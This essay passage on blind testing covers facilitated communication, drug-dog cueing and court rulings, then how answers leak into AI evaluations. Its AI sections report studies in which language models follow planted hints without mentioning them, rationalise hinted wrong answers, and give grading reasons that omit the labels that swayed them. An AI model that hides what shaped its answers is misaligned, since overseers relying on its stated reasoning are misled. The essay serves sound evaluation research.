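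Facilitators may also have to accept that they invented a relationship. *Putting FC/S2C/RPM to the Test* reports that many were devastated to learn that the messages were their own. Some gave up the method and others carried on. The author would like testing to be mandatory but understands why facilitators hesitate, and recommends supporting both the facilitator and the disabled person before, during and after a test.

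Janyce Boynton had even more at stake, because learning that she had written Betsy Wheaton's messages meant learning that she, not Betsy, had accused the girl's parents. She deserves credit for accepting the result, though her earlier sincerity was little evidence that the method worked.

Police departments have a financial reason to prefer dogs that alert often. In most US states, an alert by a certified dog gives police the right to search a car, and departments can often keep money they find. Andy Falco, a former handler who now testifies for defence lawyers, told NPR that departments care about how many cars they stop and how much money they seize. He thinks the cueing is subconscious at first but may become conscious later. Falco also has an interest, because he is paid to challenge dog evidence.

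Raising the problem can hurt a researcher's career. Lit told NPR that her study was "a real career-ender", and she could not get handlers to cooperate in further research. Handlers were best placed to help her improve the study, so their refusal may be why it remained so prominent for years despite its weaknesses.

These motives help explain why people keep raising objections that the open trials have already answered, but they don't show that any objection is wrong.

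### How courts treat claims of cueing

*Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) found that US courts generally rejected claims that a handler had cued a dog, particularly when training, certification or field records suggested that the dog was reliable. Some courts accepted that only the handler could say whether the dog had alerted, which would mean that no video or expert could show that a handler was mistaken.

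Courts have misread controls in several decisions. In a Michigan case, the handler led her dog round both a test car and the suspect's car, and it alerted only at the suspect's. The court thought this made cueing less likely. But according to the defence expert, the handler knew which car was under suspicion, so she could have cued the dog at that car alone. The test car would have been a useful control only if she had not known which car was the suspect's.

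An Iowa court reasoned that a handler could not have cued his dog to the place where officers found drugs unless he already knew they were there. Ensminger and Papet reject this reasoning because handlers can cue dogs where there are no drugs. A handler who guesses where drugs are will also sometimes be right.

Other courts looked for evidence that did not depend on the handler. In a Nebraska case, a trooper said that his dog had not scratched as it was trained to do, but had sniffed more intensely in a way that perhaps only he would recognise. The court required a sign that others could observe. In Arizona in 2009, a court excluded a dog's alert partly because the dog had made a false alert during certification. The trial court noted that old odours might have explained the dog's record on the road, but asked what explained the false alert in the test.

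The leading case concerned a Florida police dog called Aldo. His handler kept field records only when he made an arrest, so nobody could work out how often Aldo had alerted without officers finding anything. The Florida Supreme Court held that training and certification were not enough to show that a dog was reliable, and that courts should also consider its performance in the field.

In Florida v. Harris (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. It held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in a controlled setting, a court can presume that the dog's alert justifies a search, unless the defendant offers contrary evidence. The defendant can challenge the certification or training, or argue that the officer cued the dog, consciously or not. The justices preferred controlled tests to field records because lingering odours make it hard to tell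 which alerts in the field were false.

That is a good reason to prefer controlled tests, but the Court did not require them to be blind. Its presumption therefore covers dogs certified by evaluators who knew where the drugs were. The narcotics teams that Quigley-McBride and colleagues studied did much worse in double-blind tests, so whether a dog's certification test was blind could matter a great deal to a defendant. A defence lawyer would do better to ask what the evaluator knew than to argue about a hand gesture on a video.

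### What professional bodies and governments did

Professional bodies turned against facilitated communication soon after the controlled tests. The American Academy of Pediatrics stated in October 1993 that studies had repeatedly shown that it was not scientifically valid for autistic people. By 1998, the American Psychological Association, the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) and at least three other organisations had also opposed it. ASHA later extended its opposition to the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate. These statements are credible because of the tests behind them and are not separate evidence. Not all specialists agree with them. In *A 30-Year Journey From Skepticism to Acceptance*, Prizant (2026) describes how he came to accept assisted communication after decades as a speech-language pathologist.

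US government advisers on autism have recently moved towards supporting the spelling methods. In January 2026, Kennedy appointed several advocates of these methods, including Bonker, to the Interagency Autism Coordinating Committee. In April, the committee issued a resolution that included Bonker's wording that "robust" communication programmes are essential. Such programmes could include picture cards and speech-generating devices as well as assisted spelling, but Bonker has separately urged the health department to support training in spelling.

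The committee's draft strategic plan of July 2026 would have public programmes support a method when "individualized, experience-based evidence" suggests that it works for the person, according to passages quoted in ASHA's *Comments on the IACC Strategic Plan, 2026–2028* (2026). The draft also states that a lack of controlled studies of text-based methods does not prove them ineffective.

ASHA replied that controlled research, most recently from July 2026, had failed to show that the disabled person was the author. This reply doesn't distinguish the older, touch-based method from the letter-board methods. Controlled tests of the touch-based method exist, and their results were unfavourable. The July 2026 paper is a review by Schlosser and colleagues, who found no adequate authorship test of the letter-board methods and advise against adopting them until independent studies have shown that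 they are valid. The committee is therefore right that missing studies prove nothing either way, but it doesn't follow that experience can take their place. A message-passing test of one speller would also be individualised evidence, and much better than a helper's impressions.

The National Council on Severe Autism's *Public Comment on the Draft IACC Strategic Plan 2026–2028* (2026) supported much of the plan but objected to what it called a rejection of scientific consensus. The IACC nevertheless approved its plan. The Autism Society (2026) and 11 other organisations protested on 2 September that members had received nearly half of the public comments only the day before the meeting. They objected to the process but disagreed among themselves about the content. The committee's advice is not binding, according to KSL's *Kennedy advisers propose doubling US autism spending on care, family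 support*.

States are divided too. In July 2026, California's State Council on Developmental Disabilities' *Policy on Inclusive Communications* (2026) endorsed access to spelling and typing and said that the services system should pay for communication support. In New York, legislators have repeatedly rewritten a bill on the communication rights of disabled people, as the versions in the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7363C* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the mental hygiene law* (2025) show:

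| Version | What it would protect |
|---|---|
| Assembly, original | "Validated" methods, with no definition of the word and with facilitated communication on the list |
| Assembly, version A | Methods that professional bodies accept and that produce independent communication; facilitated communication and hand-held letter boards excluded |
| Assembly, version B | Any method that meets the person's needs, including spelling boards |
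| Assembly, version C | Any communication supports that meet the person's needs |
| Senate, version C | "Validated" supports, meaning evidence-based methods with demonstrated results in autonomous communication |

The Assembly passed version C of its bill in 2025. The Senate's current version dates from March 2026 and was still in the Disabilities Committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *NY S07792* (2025).

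The Senate's definition uses the right criterion but applies it to the method rather than to the individual. Someone who learned to spell with a helper and can now pass a blind test is communicating independently, even if most other users of the method are not. Version A partly allowed for this by accepting independent typing. A law could go further and protect any arrangement in which the individual has passed an authorship test.

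### The costs of testing and of not testing

A message-passing test takes a few sessions and may upset the speller, the facilitator and the family. The most serious possible error is failing a speller who really is the author, because other people might then stop listening to them. Open trials and a second session on another day reduce the risk of this error. Keeping the person's other communication aids and offering new ones limits the harm if it still happens.

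Not testing can do much more harm. WSJ Free Expression cites a book by the medical historian Amy Lutz that counts more than 60 cases by 1994 in which facilitated messages alleged sexual abuse. Some of the accusations may have been true, but courts and social workers had to act on them without knowing who had made them. A false accusation can separate a child from a parent for months. If abuse did happen, an unreliable message may make the case harder to prove.

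Less dramatic mistakes may be more common. ASHA points out that health workers may rely on a patient's messages to learn about pain or to establish whether the patient consents to treatment. If the messages come from the helper, the patient has not been consulted. Families also spend limited time and money on a method that could be displacing others. After her son's first session, D'Erasmo told him that she would never make him count change again. That spared him some dull lessons if he wrote the answers in that session, but if he didn't, he may have lost the chance to learn a useful skill.

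The case for testing is therefore strongest when others are about to act on a message in ways that are hard to undo, such as arresting someone, operating on the speller or ending a child's lessons. A choice between two drinks hardly needs a screen and headphones, because the speller can push the wrong one away.

For detection dogs, the main drawbacks of double-blind testing are the time it takes to organise and the risk of losing teams that have passed easier tests. Police departments and certifying bodies bear these burdens, but unreliable dogs mostly harm drivers who have no contraband in their cars and no say in how the dogs are tested.

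## Keeping the answer out of what an AI system is shown

A blind test of an AI system starts with the text the system receives. Most of the systems discussed here are language models, which take in text, called the prompt, and write text in reply. The prompt can include instructions, a question, documents and web search results.

Testers of language models have one advantage over testers of animals. Nobody could play back the tiny jerk of von Osten's head, but anyone can save a prompt and look through it later for the answer. They still have to know what to look for. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure it's 12, but can you check?" and the system replies "12", the user may be the author of that answer. (A system may also repeat an answer from the text it learned from in training, which is a separate problem because no change to the prompt removes it.)

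### Leading questions

People who know an answer often ask a different question from people who don't. Suppose a doctor tests an AI system on an old case that turned out to be lupus. She may ask "Could this be lupus?", or leave out a test result that misled her colleagues at the time. A doctor with a new patient wouldn't know to do either. If the system then says lupus, its answer comes partly from what the first doctor already knew.

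As a control, the tester writes one set of instructions before anyone sees the answers and uses it for every question. Fixed wording can't reveal the right answer to a particular question, but it can bias all the answers in one direction. Asking "What is wrong with this contract?" can lead the system to report a fault in every contract, so the test should include some sound contracts as blank trials.

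Fixed instructions don't keep hints of the answer out of the case descriptions, which differ from one question to the next. Someone who doesn't know the diagnosis should prepare the descriptions, or the tester can use the patient's notes exactly as they stood before anyone made the diagnosis.

### Planting a wrong hint

When a user suggests the right answer and the system agrees, nobody can tell which of them supplied it. Researchers find out by planting a hint that points to a wrong answer, which serves the same purpose as showing a facilitator and a speller different pictures. The false hint is easier to arrange than the picture test or misleading a dog handler, because the researcher only has to type it into the prompt.

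Miles Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test of this kind in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts they suggested a wrong answer. In others they included worked examples in which the right option was always (A), then asked a question with a different answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The systems wrote out their reasoning before each answer but hardly ever mentioned the hint.

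In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, repeated the exercise with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's opinion, a pattern marking the right options, and hidden data that contained an answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, did so 39% of the time.

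Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 newer or comparable models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions once without a hint and once with each hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 hinted runs, or about 29%.

| Test | System | How often it acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% |
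| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | 39% |
| Young | 12 models | 39.7% for the lowest, 89.9% for the highest |
| Young | The same 12, when the hint was a user's opinion | 53.9% |

These percentages depend heavily on what researchers count as an acknowledgement. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, also tested DeepSeek-R1 and found that it described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young mentions an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance.

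A model's reasoning can also mention a hint without showing that the hint decided the answer. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), a replication with eleven models, therefore reports separately how often the reasoning named the hint but concealed its influence. Some of the answers it describes came with no reasoning, and others came before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not have produced them.

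*CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method meant to make models more open about such influences, gives examples in which the reasoning comes first. On a question about a sequence of numbers, seven versions of a model all gave the correct answer, 1, but changed to 0 when a hint suggested it. Most of them argued that 0 was correct without mentioning the hint. In another example, the planted data gave a wrong answer of 0.24609375 and described it as peer-reviewed. One response included the line "Let's recalculate to match the expected answer."

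The researchers chose these examples to show their method's effect, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common such answers are. They do show that a written calculation is poor evidence that the system calculated its answer.

In a test of ability, a correct hint is the greater danger because it raises the score and looks like success. Systems may also mention correct hints least. Young cites a study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles in which the model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026), researchers took questions that models had got wrong and added "I think the answer is [the right answer] but I'm not sure". They wanted cases in which the model then answered correctly without mentioning the suggestion, and they excluded only three because the reasoning mentioned deferring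 to the user.

A tester therefore can't rely on the system's account of how it reached an answer to find leaks. An account that mentions a hint is useful, but one that doesn't is only weak evidence that there was no hint. As with facilitators, the remedy is to keep the answer out of what the system is shown, rather than to ask for a fuller account.

### How often do systems follow a wrong hint?

How often a system adopts a hint depends on what other evidence it has. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), researchers gave models all the evidence needed to answer a question and a confident but wrong hint. The models adopted the hint in 9.1% of all model-question pairs, and in 5.9% of the 1,641 pairs where the model had answered correctly from the same evidence without a hint.

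The lower figure better measures how often a hint overturned an answer the model could give by itself, because the higher one includes questions the model could not reliably answer. A hint could more easily sway the model on those questions.

The effect of evidence was clearer in a smaller set of nine questions from the same study. The wrong hint affected the models' answers when the accompanying text was neutral, but when the text settled the question, no model repeated the hint in any of 180 responses. A test that provides decisive evidence can therefore make a system look resistant to suggestion even if it would follow a user's opinion on a harder question.

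An average over several models can also mislead someone choosing one of them, because the models may differ widely. In one comparison of four models, Nemotron accounted for 25 of the 33 adopted hints. When the researchers worded the hint more insistently, Nemotron's count rose to 51, while the combined count for the other three fell from eight to six.

Planted hints are usually plain statements, which makes them easier to study than the cues people give by accident. A system that ignores "the answer is C" may still choose C when the question describes that option in more detail than the others. The experiments measure how readily a system follows a particular kind of hint, but not how much of the answer leaked into a given test.

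### Separating ability from hint-following

An invented example shows why a tester needs three conditions. Systems A and B each answer the same 100 four-option questions. Each can work out 52 answers and guesses the other 48, spreading its guesses evenly over the options. Guessing adds 12 right answers, so each scores 64.

The tester then adds hints. System A follows a hint on a quarter of all the questions, including some it could have worked out. System B follows a hint on a quarter of the questions it would otherwise have guessed, and ignores hints on the rest.

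| Answer given | No hint, A or B | Right hint, A or B | Wrong hint, A | Wrong hint, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 64 | 73 | 48 | 61 |
| The one that the wrong hint names | 12 | 9 | 34 | 21 |
| One of the other two | 24 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

With a right hint, both systems score 73. Someone who had only ever tested them with leading questions would overestimate both by nine points and think them equally good. With a wrong hint, A drops to 48, because the hint overturns 13 answers that A could have worked out and 3 lucky guesses. B loses only the 3 lucky guesses.

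A system's score with right hints minus its score with wrong hints gives the number of questions on which it followed the hint. This is 73 − 48 = 25 for A and 73 − 61 = 12 for B. Counting how often each system chose the hinted wrong answer would give 34 and 21. Both counts are nine too high, because each system would have chosen that answer nine times without the hint.

The score to report as ability is the one without a hint, corrected for guessing. If a system knows k of the 100 answers and guesses evenly among four options on the rest, it should score k + (100 − k)/4. A score of 64 then gives k = 52. A real system's guesses are rarely so even, so 52 is an estimate. On a single question, a right answer despite a wrong hint is much better evidence of ability than a right answer after a right hint.

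A hundred questions are also rather few. If the results for each question were independent, two equally suggestible systems would show a gap at least as large as the one between 48 and 61 about 6% of the time. A system's answer to the same question can also vary from run to run, so a change after a hint may have nothing to do with the hint.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes an experiment that dealt with this variation by asking each question repeatedly. Two small models answered each question 500 times in each condition, and a third answered it 200 times. The question came either without a hint or with a sentence stating that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was a certain letter. The researchers first measured how often each model picked each option without a hint. They then chose hinted options across the whole range, from ones the model almost never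 picked to ones it almost always picked.

The dog is a useful control because its opinion carries no information about the right answer. If an answer becomes more common when the dog favours it, merely mentioning the letter has an effect. Any further increase when a professor favours it would show the effect of claimed authority.

### Clues in the answer options

A multiple-choice question can reveal its answer even if nobody adds a hint. Question writers often make the right option longer and more carefully worded than the others. They also tend to invent wrong options by changing parts of the right one. If the choices are sodium chloride, sodium bromide, potassium chloride and calcium oxide, sodium chloride is a good guess, because two of the others differ from it by one word.

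To check for this, the tester removes the question and shows the model only the answer options. Nishant Balepur, Abhilasha Ravichander and Rachel Rudinger did this in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) with four models of the time and three well-known question sets. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the model did better than always choosing the most common answer would have, in one case by 33 percentage points.

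The researchers found no evidence that memorization alone explained these scores. The models seemed to compare the options with one another, and they could sometimes work out roughly what the missing question was. A chemistry test is not meant to measure the ability to reconstruct a question from its answers.

A system with a high options-only score may still have used the question when it had one, just as a student who could pass a chemistry test by picking the longest answers may also know chemistry. If a system scores 70% with the question and 45% without it, the 45% shows that the test is faulty. But the 25-point difference doesn't measure the system's knowledge, because the system may have known many of the answers that it could also have guessed.

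Repairing the questions is better than adjusting the scores. The writer can replace options until the system's score when it sees only the options falls to about 25%, the level of chance for four options. The writer can also ask for a written answer with no options, although someone then has to decide whether each answer is close enough.

### Follow-up prompts from someone who knows

In a conversation, the person can steer the system after seeing its first answer. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compared this to Clever Hans in his essay *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?* (2023). He argued that when a person who can tell right solutions from wrong ones keeps prompting a model, the model may only be guessing while the person steers it, perhaps unintentionally. The person would then deserve the credit for the final answer.

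Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly in one attempt out of five, and the attempts are independent. A user who knows the answer asks "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer and stops when the right one appears. Within five attempts, this user will see the right answer 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, of the time. A user who doesn't know the answer can't tell when to stop. If he always takes the fifth answer, he will be right 20% of the time.

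A follow-up can cue the model without containing any facts about the subject. A user who falls silent after the right answer signals the model to stop, much as Hans's questioners did with him. "Are you sure?" is also a cue if the user asks it only after mistakes, because the model then has a reason to change its answer whenever the user asks.

Real users ask follow-up questions, which is a good reason to allow them in a test, but when they stop should not depend on whether the system has answered correctly. The tester can write the messages beforehand, send the same number after right and wrong answers, and count only the final answer. If the conversation has to be freer than that, the person typing should not know the correct answer.

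An expert who doesn't know the answer may still recognise a promising one. She may lose interest in nine suggestions and ask for more detail about the tenth, which makes her judgement part of the result. This is a fault if the claim is that the system did the work alone, but not if the claim is that it helps experts.

Kambhampati prefers to have a separate program check whether a solution works. Like the knowledgeable user, the program contributes by rejecting wrong answers, but everyone can see what it contributed. The result then belongs to the model and the program together. This is a fair test when users will also have the program, as programmers do when they run their code to check it.

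The tester should keep every message, including those from conversations that produced nothing useful. Someone who doesn't know the answer can then read only the human messages and try to guess it. If the reader succeeds, the messages revealed the answer. A failed guess is less conclusive, since the model may pick up clues that the reader missed.

### Answers in files and on the web

Many tests now give a system a folder of files or let it search the web. The folder may contain the answer because whoever prepared the task solved it there first. The answer could be in a finished copy of the work, an old version, a comment, or a file name. It may also be on the web, since researchers often publish test questions with their answers, and other people discuss them.

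Whether looking up a published solution counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to establish. Finding the solution shows that the system can find information, but it is no evidence that the system can solve the problem itself. The tester should decide before the test which ability is being claimed and write down which sources the system may use.

The safest way to prepare a folder is to start with an empty one and add only what a real user would have. Deleting the answer from the folder where someone solved the task is riskier, because the tester has to remember every place the answer might be. A second person who doesn't know the solution can then search the finished folder for it. If the task involves web searches, the tester can run it with and without web access and list every page the system opened.

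pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* describes a test in which some of the earlier answers were within reach. Claude Science, Anthropic's research tool, designed proteins to attach to 15 targets, and laboratories checked whether they did. Between 22.6% and 26.7% of the designs worked when the system took all the targets in one session, depending on the model, and 35.1% worked when it took each target separately. The usual rate is 10% to 15%.

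Six of the targets were also the subject of design contests. Claude had access to the contest entries for four of them and was instructed to limit its use of them. Such an instruction is a weak control, as it was when Wegner and colleagues asked students to answer at random.

Claude may not have used the entries it had access to, and even if it did, some of the proteins still attached to their targets in the laboratory. But the comparison with human contestants is less convincing for those four contests than for the other two. It would help to report the two groups separately and to check whether the successful designs resembled contest entries more closely than the failed ones did. The researchers also chose some targets because people had studied them extensively, which provides good human designs for comparison but also means that published solutions exist.

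New questions avoid most of these problems if their answers aren't anywhere the system can look. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* mentions CASP, a long-running contest in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins and the organisers compare the predictions with structures not yet published. Entrants can't look up these structures, so the organisers don't need to trust them not to.

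Privately held questions are the next best choice, but they work only while they stay private. Each use exposes them to whoever runs the system, and a question that people discuss online after the test may turn up in a later search. The tester should keep some questions unused, so that a later comparison can show whether scores on the used ones have risen faster.

### Who discovered the enzyme system?

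Scientific discoveries are harder to judge because there is no answer key. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes. The new system, ART, occurs mainly in viruses that infect bacteria, and nobody yet knows what it does.

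Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search DNA databases for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. About 950 copies of Claude worked for 21 hours, picked out some 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One copy found a repeating pattern of DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase and reported it. Human scientists then analysed the finding and tested it in the laboratory.

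Goel (2026) explains in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* that other researchers had already identified the enzyme in a large virus. Claude's apparent contribution was to see that the repeats and a neighbouring gene might matter.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, says his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre told CNN that he had put drafts of his dissertation and his analyses into a private Claude account. He does not claim that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he cannot show that it did.

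Mestre says information about his group's work may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. The two groups may also have found the same thing independently. The databases were public, and according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system.

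If the reported request was the only human contribution before the agent's report, it revealed very little of the answer. It specified which family of enzymes Claude should examine, but there were more than 200,000 of them, and the word "interesting" gave no hint about repeats. However, Goel describes the agents as specialised, so someone or something must have divided the work among them. An instruction to look for repeated DNA beside each gene would have given away a large part of the discovery. The published descriptions don't mention such an instruction, but the full log of messages would show whether there was one.

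Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists and that the lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. People with that background might well steer a search towards something that looks like CRISPR without noticing. Their expertise is a reason to check the instructions, but it isn't evidence of what the instructions contained.

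According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic says that its researchers contributed only the initial instructions and the laboratory experiments, and that the agents decided which leads to pursue. If the scientists chose this lead from the final 20, their choice was also part of the discovery, though an agent had already pointed out the pattern.

Anthropic could test the training explanation by asking the same version of Claude about these enzymes without giving it the database or web access. It would need to be the same version because later models may learn about ART from the news. If Claude described the repeats and the neighbouring gene, it must have learned about them beforehand. If it didn't, the explanation would be weaker but still possible, because a model may recognise something that it can't recall. The company could also check whether Mestre's conversations were among the training data.

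A false-information condition would be more informative. The researchers could alter a copy of the database, removing the repeats beside this enzyme and adding a similar, invented pattern beside another. They would then give new agents the altered copy and the original instructions, with no access to outside sources. Agents that worked from the data should report the invented pattern and not the real one. If any agents reported the real one, the answer must have come from somewhere else, such as the instructions or their training.

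Success would show that the system can find such a pattern when the instructions don't describe it. It would not prove how the original search went, and the log is better evidence of that. It also would not settle who was first. If Mestre's group described ART before September, it deserves credit for that even if Claude found ART without help.

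## Keeping graders from knowing whose answer they mark

Even if a system never saw the right answer, its grader can give it credit it didn't earn. The grader, whether a person or another language model, may mark differently after learning who wrote an answer, which answer the tester hopes will win, or what mark another grader gave. The tester can hide all of this information. Some graders also favour whichever answer comes first, and because the tester can't hide the order, they have to vary it.

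Blinding graders matters most when marking takes judgement. A grader choosing the better of two essays has much more room for favouritism than one checking whether a number is 12.

### Doctors who know who got the treatment

Some clinical trials measured the effect of graders' knowledge directly by having two groups assess the same outcome, one that knew which treatment each patient had received and one that didn't. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) combined 21 such trials, covering 4,391 patients, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. Most of the outcomes called for judgement, such as whether a wound had healed.

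| Group | Failures recorded by assessors who didn't know | Failures recorded by assessors who knew | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| New treatment | 649 | 421 | 35% fewer |
| Comparison | 686 | 563 | 18% fewer |

Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received were more optimistic about all of them than blinded assessors were, especially those given the new treatment. The reviewers compared odds ratios, which divide the odds of failure with the new treatment by the odds without it. On average, the odds ratio from unblinded assessors was 0.64 times the one from blinded assessors (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96). An odds ratio of 0.80 under blinded assessment would therefore be about 0.51 under unblinded assessment.

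People often quote this as a 36% exaggeration, but that figure refers to the odds, not to how many more patients seemed to recover. Measured by the risk of failure, the exaggeration was 22%. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* gives a range of 27% to 68% from three reviews, but these percentages don't all measure the same thing. The highest comes from rating scales, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* gives the same difference as 0.23 standard deviations. If that was a 68% increase, the effect measured by blinded graders was only about 0.34 standard deviations, so even a modest bias is a large percentage of it.

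Reclassifying just 3% of the patients would have removed the bias in the median trial. The two sets of assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, so a tester can't take good agreement between graders as evidence that they are unbiased. Disagreements in both directions largely cancel out, but even a few can bias the result if they all favour the same side.

There is also substantial evidence that blinding assessors makes little difference. Moustgaard (2020) examined 142 meta-analyses and found no evidence that a lack of blinding changed the results on average. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found no difference between blinded and unblinded assessors in trials that recorded side effects of medicines, even when outcomes were subjective.

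Those two studies compared different trials, which may differ in much more than blinding. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) separated comparisons within the same trials from comparisons between trials. The within-trial comparisons gave a ratio of 0.86, which they rated as moderately certain evidence of bias. The one between-trial comparison that adjusted for other differences gave 1.04, which they rated as very uncertain.

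Comparing blinded and unblinded assessors within the same trial gives better evidence that knowing the treatment changes marks than comparing different trials, because the patients are the same. But researchers may be more likely to use two sets of assessors when they already suspect bias, so these trials may overstate how large it usually is. The bias also varies too much to correct unblinded marks by subtracting a standard amount. Hiding the treatment from assessors is much easier than working out afterwards how far knowing it swayed them.

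### False labels on the same answers

A language model's marking is easier to test, because researchers can give the model the same two answers again with different labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) tested six models this way, all now fairly old, using 100 pairs of explanations written for an online forum and 100 pairs of short stories. Each model chose the better text in each pair and gave a brief reason.

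After each pair of answers, the researchers added a sentence labelling each one. The labels gave the answer's source ("human", "expert", "language model" or "unknown"), its date (1950 or 2025), or a description of its author (old or young, educated or uneducated, male or female, black or white). The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again, keeping the answers in the same order so that a preference for the first one couldn't explain a change.

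The table shows the results for stories. A shift of 16 means the model chose an answer 16 percentage points more often when that answer had the favoured label than when the other answer did.

| Grader | Dated 2025, not 1950 | By a human, not a language model | By an educated author, not an uneducated one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
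| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |
| Reasons that mentioned the label | 0–5% | 0–1.5% | 1.5–13% |

Every model also favoured older authors, Claude 3 Haiku by 29 points. None of their explanations for choosing one story over another mentioned the author's age.

The shifts were smaller for the factual explanations, averaging 18 points across all the labels, compared with 23 for stories. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points towards the newer explanation but never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen mentioned it in about half of their reasons (46% and 57%) but still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Compared with an unknown source, calling the author an expert shifted GPT-4o by 18 points in the author's favour, and calling the author human shifted it by 7.

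Some of these shifts may be chance. On the factual explanations, GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama favoured "human" over "language model" by only 6 or 7 points. The labels for gender and ethnicity produced shifts of up to 8 points in no consistent direction, which Marioriyad and colleagues reasonably treat as no effect. The small preferences for human authors all point the same way, so they are more convincing together than separately.

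A grader's stated reasons can be a poor guide to what influenced its choices. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the factual explanations, but its choices hardly changed when the ethnicity labels were swapped. So a grader can mention a label that had little effect and omit one that influenced its choice, much as the tested systems did with hints in their prompts.

Such labels are a fair way to decide whom to trust, since experts are right more often than strangers and an explanation from 1950 may be out of date. But if the test is meant to find out whether experts write better answers, a grader who gives them extra marks for being experts has assumed the result.

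A label can also change which question the grader answers. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 political and social topics. Each model rated every statement once without a source and once with each of nine sources, most of them false, for a total of 192,000 ratings. When no source was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model.

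All four models agreed less when the supposed author was "a person from China". For DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, agreement fell by 6 points overall and by 24 on international relations. Its agreement with one statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as being from China, on the assumption that a Chinese author would support the Chinese government's position. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favour of public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American.

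In those two examples, the models seem to have rated whether the statement suited the author instead of whether they agreed with it. Clearer instructions might help, but removing the author's identity is safer. Germani and Spitale found much smaller effects when they changed only whether the author was a person or a language model. Mistral's agreement with statements attributed to a language model was 0.85 points lower than with no source. That drop is smaller than the shifts in the story comparisons, but most ratings were already near the top of the scale. A small change in a rating can also still reverse a choice between two similar answers.

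### What share of verdicts does the label decide?

Suppose a grader compares 100 pairs of answers, each with one answer from system X and one from system Y. The tester first labels X's answers "human" and Y's "machine", then swaps the labels and has the grader mark the same pairs again. The results are:

| What the grader chose | Pairs |
|---|---|
| X's answer both times | 40 |
| Y's answer both times | 34 |
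| The answer labelled "human" both times | 22 |
| The answer labelled "machine" both times | 4 |

X wins 62 pairs when its answers have the "human" label (40 + 22) and 44 when they don't (40 + 4). A tester who used only one set of labels would have reported a clear win or a clear loss for X. The average of the two runs is 53, close to a tie.

The verdict changed in 26 pairs, but not all of these changes can be attributed to the label, because graders are sometimes inconsistent even when nothing has changed. Inconsistency probably explains the four changes that went against the grader's usual preference, and by chance it should have produced about four more in the other direction. Subtracting those four from the 22 changes that followed the preference leaves 18, so the label decided about 18% of the verdicts. The tester can check this by having the grader mark the pairs again with the same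 labels. If about eight verdicts change, four in each direction, the estimate is supported.

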